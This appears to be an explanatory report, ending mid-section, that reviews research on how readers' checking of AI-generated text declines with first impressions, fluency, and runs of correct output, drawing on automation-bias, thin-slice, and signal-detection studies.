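# How long AI-generated content must stay coherent before people stop checking it

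## What it means to check AI output, and how checking is measured

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text and computer code that people read, approve and act on. Some of that output is wrong, and often only the reader is in a position to notice. A common worry is that readers check less closely the longer the output keeps looking right, so a late mistake gets less scrutiny than an early one. This worry predates chatbots. Researchers first described people deferring to automated advice in aviation and later in medicine, according to the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Researchers still disagree about how long output must look right before people check it less, partly because different studies measure different things.

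In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*, Sarah Constantin (2019) noticed that sample texts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, passed as real when she skimmed them but stopped making sense when she read carefully. A fake press release about unicorns sounded like any science press release, but it gave the animals four horns and said they were named after their one distinctive horn. What she noticed also depended on her interest in the topic. A sample on Spanish history, which interested her, seemed absurd, while one on video games, which didn't, seemed fine. A few acquaintances found nothing wrong even when asked to look for flaws. This evidence is one reader's introspection about samples that OpenAI had picked for quality, so it can't be used to estimate how often readers miss such errors, but it does show that the same text can pass or fail depending on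 how a person reads it.

### Coherent text and correct text

Close reading was enough to expose GPT-2, because its errors lay in the plain sense of the sentences. Newer models seldom slip that way. An invented example of what they can produce instead:

> The town library lent 48,200 books in 2024 and 53,020 in 2025, a rise of 12%. Most of the growth came from the children's section, which began opening on Sundays in March.

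The paragraph is coherent, meaning that it reads smoothly and has no visible contradictions. It is also wrong, because the rise is 10%, which a reader can find only by doing the division. If the figure of 48,200 were wrong too, rereading would not reveal it, and somebody would have to check the library's records. In this report, subtle errors are ones like these, which leave the text coherent and cause no visible failure.

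In 2023 a New York attorney filed a legal brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up. The invented citations looked like valid ones, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, but looking up the cases would have exposed them at once. Checking is any act that could reveal the particular error, such as opening a source, running a test, recomputing a figure or asking for evidence.

### Three scales for "how long"

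The length of a stretch of good output can be measured on at least three scales. The first is position within a single output, in sentences, pages or lines of code. The second is the number of outputs in a clean run, a series in which the reader has encountered no errors. The third is time spent on the task, in minutes.

Position within an output, the number of outputs checked, and the time spent checking can vary separately. An editor on page 30 of an AI-drafted report may have been reading for an hour without finishing one output. A programmer approving small code changes might get through fifty in that hour, each too short for position within it to matter much. In experiments, however, the number of outputs and the time spent usually increase together, so a drop in checking by the fiftieth item could come from the run of good results or from tiredness. To tell which, an experimenter has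 to vary the number of items or the length of a session while holding the other constant, for instance by spreading the same fifty items over several short sessions.

### Trust, reliance, checking and detection

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will perform well. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whatever one thinks of the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the two, distinguishes them in much the same way. Detection is finding an error that is present, and the detection rate is the share of such errors that a person finds. The evidence is against measuring only the easiest of the three and treating it as a proxy for the others.

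Trust and reliance are different measures, because people can rely on a chatbot they don't trust when they are unsure of their own answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had undergraduates answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the right answer after each one. In the exit survey they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for a chatbot that had been right all four times, yet they adopted its answer to the fifth question 61% of the time. Part of that figure comes from the choice of a question on which the student had felt unsure, where chance alone would have produced a switch about 40% of the time. In a later experiment, the last question was one that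 participants had answered correctly and with confidence, and the adoption rate dropped to 21%. In interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students likewise trusted human experts more but relied on AI more.

Reliance is also a poor measure of checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with prepared chatbot answers, half of them wrong, and varied how the screen displayed the model's uncertainty. Shading individual words made people agree with the chatbot more. Showing a score for each step of the reasoning did not change agreement, but people ran fewer searches and opened fewer links, which a measure of agreement alone would have missed. Agreement also doesn't show whether a person was right to agree. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes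 that researchers typically measure reliance as acceptance of advice, whereas appropriate reliance requires accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

People can check and still miss errors. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which participants followed wrong automated advice after opening the information that contradicted it. Detection also may not rise in proportion to the amount of checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on AI reviewers, not people, by limiting how many facts each could look up in a draft with a planted defect. With no lookups the reviewers caught none of the defects, with one they caught 32%, with three 48%, and with nine, enough to cover every line, they caught all of them. Human readers may show a different pattern.

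### Hits, misses and false alarms

The detection rate can mislead, because a reader who objects to every sentence finds every error. Signal detection theory, a psychological framework for judgments made on uncertain evidence, addresses this by counting both the errors a reader misses and the correct sentences they object to. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it for people who oversee AI, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people checking AI drafts.

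A hit is an error the reader flags, and a miss is an error the reader doesn't flag. A false alarm is a correct statement the reader flags, and a correct rejection is a correct statement the reader doesn't flag. Suppose a reader goes through 120 statements, of which 20 are wrong. The invented counts below show a morning session and two possible afternoon sessions.

| Session | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
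|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 16 | 4 | 20 | 80 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Afternoon, slower to object | 10 | 10 | 5 | 95 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Afternoon, worse at telling | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Two quantities summarize each row. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reader tells wrong statements from right ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence of a problem the reader needs before objecting, so a higher c means a more lenient reader. If H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z is the function that converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

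In both afternoons the detection rate falls from 80% to 50%, so a study that counted only hits could not distinguish them. In one, the reader can still tell errors from correct text almost as well as before but has become reluctant to report them, while in the other, the ability to tell them apart has halved. The remedies would presumably differ, since a reminder of the stakes might shift a reader's criterion for reporting an error but would do little for someone who can no longer see the errors.

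A lenient criterion can be reasonable. In the formula that Peh and colleagues use, the best threshold for objecting rises with the ratio of correct statements to wrong ones and falls as the consequences of a miss get worse. That ratio is 5 to 1 in the table and would be 99 to 1 with one error per hundred statements. Someone who objects less often as a model improves may therefore be behaving sensibly, at least if the consequences stay the same.

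Checkers can also reject correct output, at least when the checkers are AI models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models judge another system's recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. The models caught nearly every error, however long the accompanying account of the steps the system had supposedly taken. But as those accounts got longer, one model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, a problem that its detection rate alone would not have revealed.

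### Asking people, logging what they do, planting errors

The easiest way to measure checking is to ask people about it, but the answers vary widely with the wording. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said that they verify chatbot answers some of the time, but only 14 people said always. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of the students using AI for each type of assignment reported at least one method of verification. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites surveys that found much less checking. In one, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and in another, fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. Asking whether people have ever checked is different from asking whether they check regularly,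 and people may also overreport checking because they like to think of themselves as careful.

Logging records what people do instead of what they report. The hiring experiment *Check the box!* logged time spent, clicks and pages visited, and Villavicencio and colleagues logged searches and opened links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used what users typed next in real conversations. Logs avoid flattering self-reports, but they miss whatever happens off the screen, such as a reader silently comparing a claim with what they already know.

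Neither method gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the material contained. Measuring that rate requires seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the material on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions thus had a large effect, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of the first ten correct ones, which would require a comparison group that never saw them.

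Seeding also has limits, because a detection rate for planted errors applies to natural ones only to the extent that the two are alike. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a benchmark of 100 errors planted in research papers, spread them evenly across categories, but its write-up acknowledges that nobody knows the mix of errors in real papers.

Two recent studies show how much results can differ between asking people whether they check AI output and logging what they do. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a project of Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. They used an open question to ask whether respondents check AI results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Some people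 said they had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool, and others said that checking defeats the purpose of a tool they use to save time. In 11% of the answers, people mentioned checking when a result looks suspicious, which Kelley and colleagues warn may let hard-to-spot errors through.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) observed how people used the sources that chatbots cite. They asked 12 undergraduates to question nine chatbots and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's sources, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5.

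Most people can check AI output at least sometimes while most sources go unopened, so the gap between the survey's 75% and the user study's 12% does not show that people exaggerate, though they may. The survey counts people who ever check, while the user study counts clicks. Someone who opens a source for one answer in ten can truthfully say yes to the survey and still have a click rate of 10%. The user study's paper also does not state what its click rate is a share of. ChatGPT gave about 9.5 references per answer, so if the rate is per reference, a student who opened one source for every answer would score about 11%. The study did not count searches made outside the chatbot, although cross-referencing with other sources was a common method among Kelley's respondents. The samples differ too, since the study observed a dozen students answering set questions and the survey asked a national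 sample about its own habits.

### Four answers, in four units

Researchers have offered four broad answers to how long AI output must stay good before people stop checking it. The first is that people decide within seconds or sentences, based on how the output looks and how it opens. The second is that people check less as good results accumulate, so the length is measured in consecutive outputs without errors. The third is that attention declines while a person watches for rare errors, so the length is measured in minutes on the task. The fourth is that people stop when checking is no longer worth the effort. In that case there is no fixed length, and the answer is a break-even error rate that depends on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed error would do.

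## The view that people decide almost at once

If people decide almost at once whether to trust a text, reading further mostly makes them more confident in that decision, and AI output needs to be coherent only very briefly before people stop checking it. An error in the second paragraph is then about as likely to go unnoticed as one on page thirty, because the reader has stopped checking before reaching either. Most of the evidence comes from psychology experiments on faces, web pages and silent video clips, so the strength of this view depends heavily on how well those results apply to sentences that can be true or false.

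### Impressions formed at a glance

The best-known experiments are about faces. In *First impressions*, Willis and Todorov (2006) showed people photographs of strangers for 100, 500 or 1,000 milliseconds and asked them to judge each face and rate their confidence in the judgment. They ran five experiments, one each on attractiveness, likeability, trustworthiness, competence and aggressiveness. About 200 people took part, and the trustworthiness experiment used 66 faces, according to Princeton University's *Snap judgments decide a face's character, psychologist finds*. Willis and Todorov compared these hurried judgments with ones people made with no time limit.

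The 100-millisecond judgments correlated with the unhurried ones at about .5 for competence and aggressiveness and just over .7 for trustworthiness, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Longer looks did not significantly raise the correlation for any of the five traits, and mainly made people more confident. With 500 milliseconds instead of 100, people were more confident, answered faster and judged the faces more harshly. With a full second, their judgments barely changed, but their confidence still rose for some traits. Impressions also became more differentiated with more time. Still, feeling surer after a longer look is poor evidence of having seen more, and the same may be true of readers who feel surer on page ten than on page one.

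People judge web pages even faster. In *Attention Web Designers* (Lindgaard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2006), participants rated the visual appeal of home pages more than once. Ratings from two half-second looks correlated at .97, and ratings from a half-second look and an unlimited one correlated at .98. Ratings from a 50-millisecond look still correlated at .97 with the half-second ratings. These figures come from the research review in *The role of visual complexity and prototypicality regarding first impression of websites* (Tuch, Presslaber and colleagues, 2012).

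Tuch and colleagues showed 59 people screenshots of company websites for between 50 and 1,000 milliseconds and asked how beautiful each one was. A pattern of random dots followed each screenshot to prevent an afterimage. People preferred visually simple pages and pages that looked like a typical company site. Both preferences appeared at 50 milliseconds and, in a second experiment with 82 people, at 17 milliseconds. The effects were smaller at 17 milliseconds than at 50. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of complexity was .38 at 17 milliseconds and .57 at 50, and the effect of typicality was .19 at 17 milliseconds and .66 at 50. So people register within 50 milliseconds whether a page looks like others of its kind. Readers of AI text may do something similar with genre. Constantin skimmed GPT-2's story about unicorns without noticing anything wrong because it sounded like a press release.

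In a study by Robins and Holmes, summarized in a review by Tuch and colleagues, 20 people also judged the same content more credible when its design was more attractive. But instant judgments of trust are less steady than the correlations above suggest. In a 2009 study by Albert and colleagues, also in that review, 64 people judged twice how much they trusted 50 websites, seeing each for 50 milliseconds. The averaged judgments from the two rounds correlated significantly, but only about half of the participants were individually consistent. In 2011, Lindgaard's group asked about appeal, trustworthiness and usability, and found more consistency both in individuals and in averages. They also found that appeal drove all three judgments, so quick judgments of trust may largely reflect how much people like a page's design.

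### Fast judgments and accurate ones

A quick judgment that matches a slower one is stable, but both can be wrong. Alexander Todorov told Princeton University that the link between facial features and character "may be tenuous at best". Over and Cook (2018), in *Where do spontaneous first impressions of faces come from?*, report that people agree about faces at above-chance levels after only 33 milliseconds. They say some of these impressions may be partly accurate, while others appear unrelated to how the people in the photographs behave.

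Research on "thin slices", or brief samples of behavior, gives the view better support because it compares quick judgments with real outcomes. Ambady and Rosenthal (1992), in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, pooled 38 results from studies in which people observed someone for under five minutes and then made a prediction about them. The overall correlation between prediction and outcome was .39. If two outcomes are equally likely, that means being right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on less than half a minute of behavior did not differ significantly in accuracy from those based on four or five minutes.

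A year later, Ambady and Rosenthal, in *Half a Minute*, had strangers rate college teachers from three silent ten-second clips of each teacher. The strangers' overall ratings correlated at .76 with end-of-semester ratings from the teachers' own students, according to a table in Lumen Learning's *Initial Impression Formation*. Accuracy did not drop significantly when Ambady cut the clips to five seconds and then to two, according to Harvard Magazine's *Snap Judgments Work* (2001). The study covered only 13 teachers, so the true correlation could plausibly lie between about .36 and .92. Babad, Avni-Babad and Rosenthal later supported the finding in *Prediction of students' evaluations from brief instances of professors' nonverbal behavior*, which predicted student ratings from nine-second clips of professors in 67 courses.

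More recent work has narrowed the claim about length. Murphy (2014) says that short and long slices give similar accuracy "in some domains". In 2007 Dana Carney and colleagues found that judgments from five-second slices were significantly less accurate than those from longer ones. In *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions*, one-minute slices predicted other measures somewhat less well than the full five minutes, but two-minute slices did nearly as well as the full five for five of the six coded behaviors.

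In the teacher study, strangers' impressions of how confident and optimistic a teacher seemed correlated strongly with the student ratings, at .82 and .84, while their impressions of honesty correlated weakly, at .32. The student ratings were also impressions, since they measured how much students liked the teaching rather than how much they learned. People can see enthusiasm in a few seconds of silent video, but they usually can't see whether a figure in a report is right. Someone who glances at the invented library paragraph and someone who reads it slowly would probably agree that it looks fine, and both would miss the wrong percentage.

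People also can't judge a text's coherence in 100 milliseconds. Adults read about four words a second, so in that time nobody finishes a sentence, let alone the two statements that a contradiction requires. At most, readers can tell whether the text looks like the kind that is usually coherent.

### Easy reading as a sign of truth

The view holds for text only if something turns a quick impression into belief. One possibility is processing fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that stood out well or poorly against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true more often. The colors were unrelated to whether the statements were true, so people apparently took ease of reading as a sign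 of truth.

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and people believe repeated statements more. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues put this "illusory truth" effect at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which is medium-sized. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is a pleated skirt worn by Scots.

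Chatbots write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so their fluency should make their errors more believable. But people can unlearn the link between ease and truth. In 2007 Christian Unkelbach trained participants on statements in which the ones that were easy to process tended to be false, and afterward they were more likely to judge such statements false. A reader who often finds well-written mistakes in a chatbot's answers might likewise stop treating good writing as a sign of accuracy.

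It is also unclear whether fluency affects how carefully people think about a text. If easy text makes people think less carefully, hard-to-read text should make them think more carefully. Adam Alter and colleagues reported such an effect in 2007, when students solved more trick math problems printed in a faint, hard-to-read font. But in 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and reported that the font had no effect on how many problems people solved. For the view to hold, easy text must both seem truer and make people think less carefully, and there is good evidence for the first claim but little for the second.

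### Believing first and doubting later

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made a more radical proposal, that people can't understand a statement without at first believing it, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. In 1990 he, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone taught participants the supposed meanings of Hopi words, such as that a monishna is a star. After each definition, the screen showed whether it was true or false. On some trials a tone sounded just afterward, and participants had to respond by pressing a button. The interruption raised the share of false definitions that people misremembered as true from about a fifth to about a third, but it did not make them more likely to misremember true definitions as false.

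Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone found larger consequences in 1993. Participants read crime reports in which red type marked the false statements, and then recommended prison sentences. The false statements made the crime sound worse for some readers and milder for others. Readers who could concentrate recommended about seven years in the first case and six in the second, so they had mostly ignored the false statements. Readers who also had to watch for a particular digit on the screen recommended about eleven years and six. If Gilbert is right, someone who reads AI output between other tasks will believe much of it because they never get to the second step. They are also worse off than Gilbert's participants because they have to find the errors themselves.

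Other psychologists have disputed how general this is. Readers have nothing to compare an invented definition with, and they learn almost nothing from being told it is false. In 2005 Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Todorov used statements that were informative even when false, and interrupting people no longer made them more likely to believe the statements. Tobias Richter and colleagues found in 2009 that people with relevant background knowledge rejected false statements quickly, even while distracted. When Myrto Pantazi and colleagues returned to the crime reports in 2018, false statements influenced participants even without a distraction, which supports a bias toward belief but not Gilbert's explanation of it. Together, these experiments suggest that people accept by default mainly what they know little about. This is a serious problem for chatbot users, who often ask because they don't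 know the answer.

Timothy Levine made a more modest claim in his 2014 truth-default theory. He argues that people usually assume that others are being honest, without considering the alternative, until something makes them suspicious. The triggers include an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest manner, an incoherent message, a conflict with known facts, and a warning from a third party. On this account, people believe by default rather than because a message is coherent, and incoherence is one of the few things that can make them stop. When a chatbot makes a subtle error, the only one of these triggers left is a warning from someone else, because the chatbot has no obvious motive to deceive, its manner is the same when it is wrong, the text is coherent, and the reader doesn't know the facts.

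The usual evidence for a truth bias comes from experiments on detecting lies. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from more than 24,000 participants in 2006 and found that people correctly classified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they called most statements true. Part of this bias may come from forcing participants to choose, since it shrank when Chris Street and Daniel Richardson let participants answer that they were unsure in a 2015 study. Street argues that people with little to go on make an informed guess, and guess "true" because most statements are true. The theory also concerns honesty, but a chatbot or a person can be wrong without lying, so someone may be sure that nobody is deceiving them and still look up a drug dose.

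### Coherence as a cue in chatbot answers

Levine's list implies that readers should become suspicious when an AI's answer contradicts itself, and some do. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Contradictions often led participants to ask more questions. One noticed that ChatGPT had given 2008 and then 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, sent three more rounds of messages to check the facts, and reached the right answer.

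Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included a paragraph of explanation, and half included links to sources. Most people get these questions wrong on their own, which is why participants who saw no explanation agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. The figures below are for answers without links.

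| Theta's answer | Explanation | Agreed with Theta | Wanted to ask a follow-up | Minutes on the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | 67.2% | 71.4% | 1.05 |
| Correct | Yes | 78.2% | 28.2% | 1.08 |
| Wrong | No | 78.2% | 65.3% | 0.89 |
| Wrong | Yes | 82.8% | 27.6% | 1.05 |

The column on follow-up questions is probably the best evidence for the view in any experiment with AI. Asking for more information is a form of checking, and one paragraph of explanation more than halved the share of people who wanted to do it, whether the answer was right or wrong. An explanation could be up to 180 words long, which takes about 45 seconds to read, yet adding one lengthened the time on a question by only about 2 seconds when the answer was correct and 10 seconds when it was wrong. People may have skimmed, although those without an explanation also spent more of their time typing follow-up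 questions. Explanations had much less effect on how often people clicked on sources. When there were links, people opened at least one for 28% of the answers without an explanation and 22% to 25% of those with one, a difference that was only marginally significant. Since Theta never replied to the follow-up questions, asking one took little effort and gained people nothing.

The experiment also gives some idea of how much coherence affects agreement. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it wasn't, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A consistent explanation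 therefore increased agreement, but a contradictory one did not. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so some of the gap may reflect those particular questions.

About 70% of responses agreed with Theta even when a single short paragraph contained a contradiction. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice these contradictions, and they warn that longer or more technical text could hide them. Many people either missed the contradiction or saw it and weren't bothered, so coherence is only a weak cue, and readers have even less to go on when an error is subtle.

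*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that readers may come to rely on surface cues over time. In the study, people whose job was to evaluate AI answers assessed responses from several language models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they increasingly went by fluency and form, and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. If people decided at once, they would have relied on these cues just as much in the first round. But Oliveira and colleagues changed both the tasks and the scoring method from round to round, so the change could come from harder material, the new scoring method, or fatigue.

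### People who decide before they read

Some people may decide whether to check before they have seen any output, which is even earlier than this view supposes. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong, but the participants didn't know this. They could search the web, question the chatbot or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

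Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 opened them for none, and the other 54 opened them for some. In the statistical model, nearly all of the variation in checking was between people and practically none was between questions. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open web pages, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so the task may have influenced their trust. Checking did not differ significantly by whether the chatbot's answer was correct, or by whether the first answer a person saw was correct, though the trend was toward more checking after a correct first answer.

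When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants said they checked under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. About half as many actually varied their use of web pages from one question to another. Part of the gap may come from people who varied other kinds of checking, such as asking a second AI. Six questions are also too few to reveal a condition that seldom arises.

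Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's manner. Half of the participants got plain answers, and the other half got the same content with emojis, emotional language and an opening "Amazing question!". After adjustment for trust and other factors, the warm version roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, but it had no significant effect on any kind of checking. Like fluency, warmth therefore seems to have changed what people concluded without changing how much they checked. The evidence for the effect on agreement is modest (p = .03), and the effect was not significant when right and wrong answers were combined.

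The 82 participants who opened web pages every time are hard to reconcile with the simple view that a good first impression stops people from checking, since the chatbot's answers were fluent and well organized for everyone. The results fit better with the idea that people arrive with a habit of checking or not checking, in which case no length of coherent output marks the point where they stop. Only 13% of participants used no outside source and asked the chatbot nothing, so complete acceptance, which some researchers call cognitive surrender, was uncommon. The setting probably encouraged checking, though. Every question came with a web search button, participants knew that the extension was recording them, and most of the people invited dropped out when they learned that they had to install it.

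### Early errors and second thoughts

If people decide almost at once whether to trust an AI system, early mistakes should reduce their trust more than the same number of late ones. Mahsan Nourani, Joanie King and Eric Ragan tested this in 2020 with a system that classified images and explained its choices. The system was equally accurate for everyone, but some participants saw its errors at the beginning and others at the end. Participants who knew the subject trusted the system less after early errors, and their trust stayed lower as they kept using it. When the early outputs were correct, participants with this knowledge adjusted their trust as later errors appeared. Novices relied on the system too much in both cases because they didn't know enough to recognize its errors.

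Early errors in this experiment had a lasting effect on the experts, but early successes did not stop them from noticing later errors. The view predicts that people will miss later errors if a system starts well. Novices did miss them, but they would have missed errors at any point, so a good start can't explain it. The order of errors matters only to people who can notice them, and even experts find subtle errors hard to notice.

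People can also revise a first impression when new information changes the meaning of what they first read or saw. In a 2015 experiment by Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson, participants read about a man who broke into his neighbors' homes and damaged them. They then learned that the houses were on fire and that he had gone in to rescue children. Their impression of him reversed, even on an indirect test meant to capture gut reactions. Todorov told Princeton University that people develop a more rounded view of someone as they get to know them. Over and Cook propose that people have a slower, deliberate way of judging others alongside the automatic one. But a reader who has stopped checking AI output may never get new information about it, so a mistaken first impression could last as long as the errors stay hidden.

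Trust in AI systems also keeps changing well after the first encounter. In 2021 Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues had 201 people search for housing in three sessions over a week, with optional advice from an AI system. They varied the accuracy of the advice between sessions and measured trust after each one. First impressions had a strong influence, but trust developed slowly over several sessions and responded to how well the system had performed. The researchers didn't measure checking, so their results don't show when people stopped verifying the advice, but they do show that trust was still changing after a week of use.

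## The view that checking fades as good results accumulate

Tolmeijer's participants were still adjusting their trust after three sessions, so people evidently learn from a system's performance as well as from their first impression of it. They may therefore start by checking its output, then check a little less each time they find nothing wrong. This idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and its best-known evidence comes from flight simulator studies in the 1990s.

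### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plant operators who have to monitor the computer running the plant and take over when it isn't working properly. Engineers install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is doing the job right. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, so Bainbridge called monitoring the computer "an impossible task". Someone who asks a chatbot a question they couldn't answer themselves is in much the same position.

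Bainbridge also wrote that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. She offered no data for this and didn't say how long the period was. She explained that a common remedy, making operators log readings to hold their attention, fails because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Having reviewers confirm on a form that they checked an AI draft could fail for the same reason.

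A good record can also make people worse at checking. Operators of an automated plant who seldom intervene forget how it behaves and lose the feel for controlling it, so they are less able to recognize a fault or deal with one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. In terms of signal detection theory, a long run of good results could make a person less sensitive to errors as well as slower to object.

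### Steady and unsteady automation

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, published what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the main experiment in more detail.

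Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a target centered and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while a computer monitored four engine gauges. When a gauge drifted out of range, the computer usually turned on a red warning light and fixed the problem within four seconds. Sometimes it missed the problem, and the participant then had ten seconds to notice and press a key before the gauge reset itself. Participants knew that the computer was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, but they were also instructed to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

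Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. For half of the participants, the computer's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%) in every block for some of them and 9 (56.25%) for the others. For the other half, reliability alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions, or twelve blocks, and the computer caught nothing in the last two.

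On average, people with the variable system detected about 82% of the failures, and people with the constant system detected about 33%. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the eleven blocks that followed. According to the 1993 paper, the effect began at about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, which brought the total to 40 participants, people only had to watch the gauges, and they detected failures very efficiently regardless of the system's reliability.

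People relaxed even with a constant system that missed seven malfunctions in sixteen. Detection did not differ significantly between that 56.25% version and the 87.5% version, although only six people used each. The constant and variable groups also saw the same number of successes on average, 23 for every 32 malfunctions. The variable group still detected far more failures, so the difference lay in how steady the results were rather than in how many were good.

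Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. People form an attitude to a device when they first use it, and the attitude hardens if the device behaves the same way each time, because nothing makes them revise it. A system whose performance keeps changing gives them a reason to stay open-minded.

Participants in the simulation also weren't told when they missed a failure; the gauge just returned to normal. Someone who used the 87.5% system and caught a third of its failures would have noticed two failures for every 42 successes, which suggests a reliability of about 95%. Readers can miss subtle errors in AI output just as easily and never find out, so a run of seemingly correct output may partly reflect how little they have been checking.

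### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers call the reduced monitoring in these experiments automation complacency. They use a related term, automation bias, for acting on a system's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the system did not flag it (an error of omission).

In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 student volunteers use a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it and the students had learned that the instruments were always right. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following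 the Computer* (2000) reported the study as a cockpit safety issue.

Some people miss events on any dull task, so the comparison with students who had no aid is important. *Automation*, a report on this research, concludes that having the aid, rather than a general tendency toward complacency, caused the omission errors. It also notes that the aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. Whether such an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious the failures are.

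Professional pilots made similar errors in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick. In simulated flights, 25 pilots of highly computerized airliners missed about 55% of the problems that the automation failed to flag. In one scenario, a false message warned of an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down although the other indicators showed no fire. When they later explained their decisions, some "remembered" indications of a fire that had never appeared, which is another reason to distrust what people say about how they checked.

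Telling pilots they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found this pattern only afterward, and the causation could run in either direction, because people who check carefully may be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable.

These studies show that people come to depend on automated aids, but they are weak evidence that dependence grows with each good result, because none of them varied the length of the aid's record. The students first used their aid that day. The pilots already had years of experience with reliable cockpits, and nobody can say how much of it they needed before they would trust a fire warning.

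### A shared cause in attention

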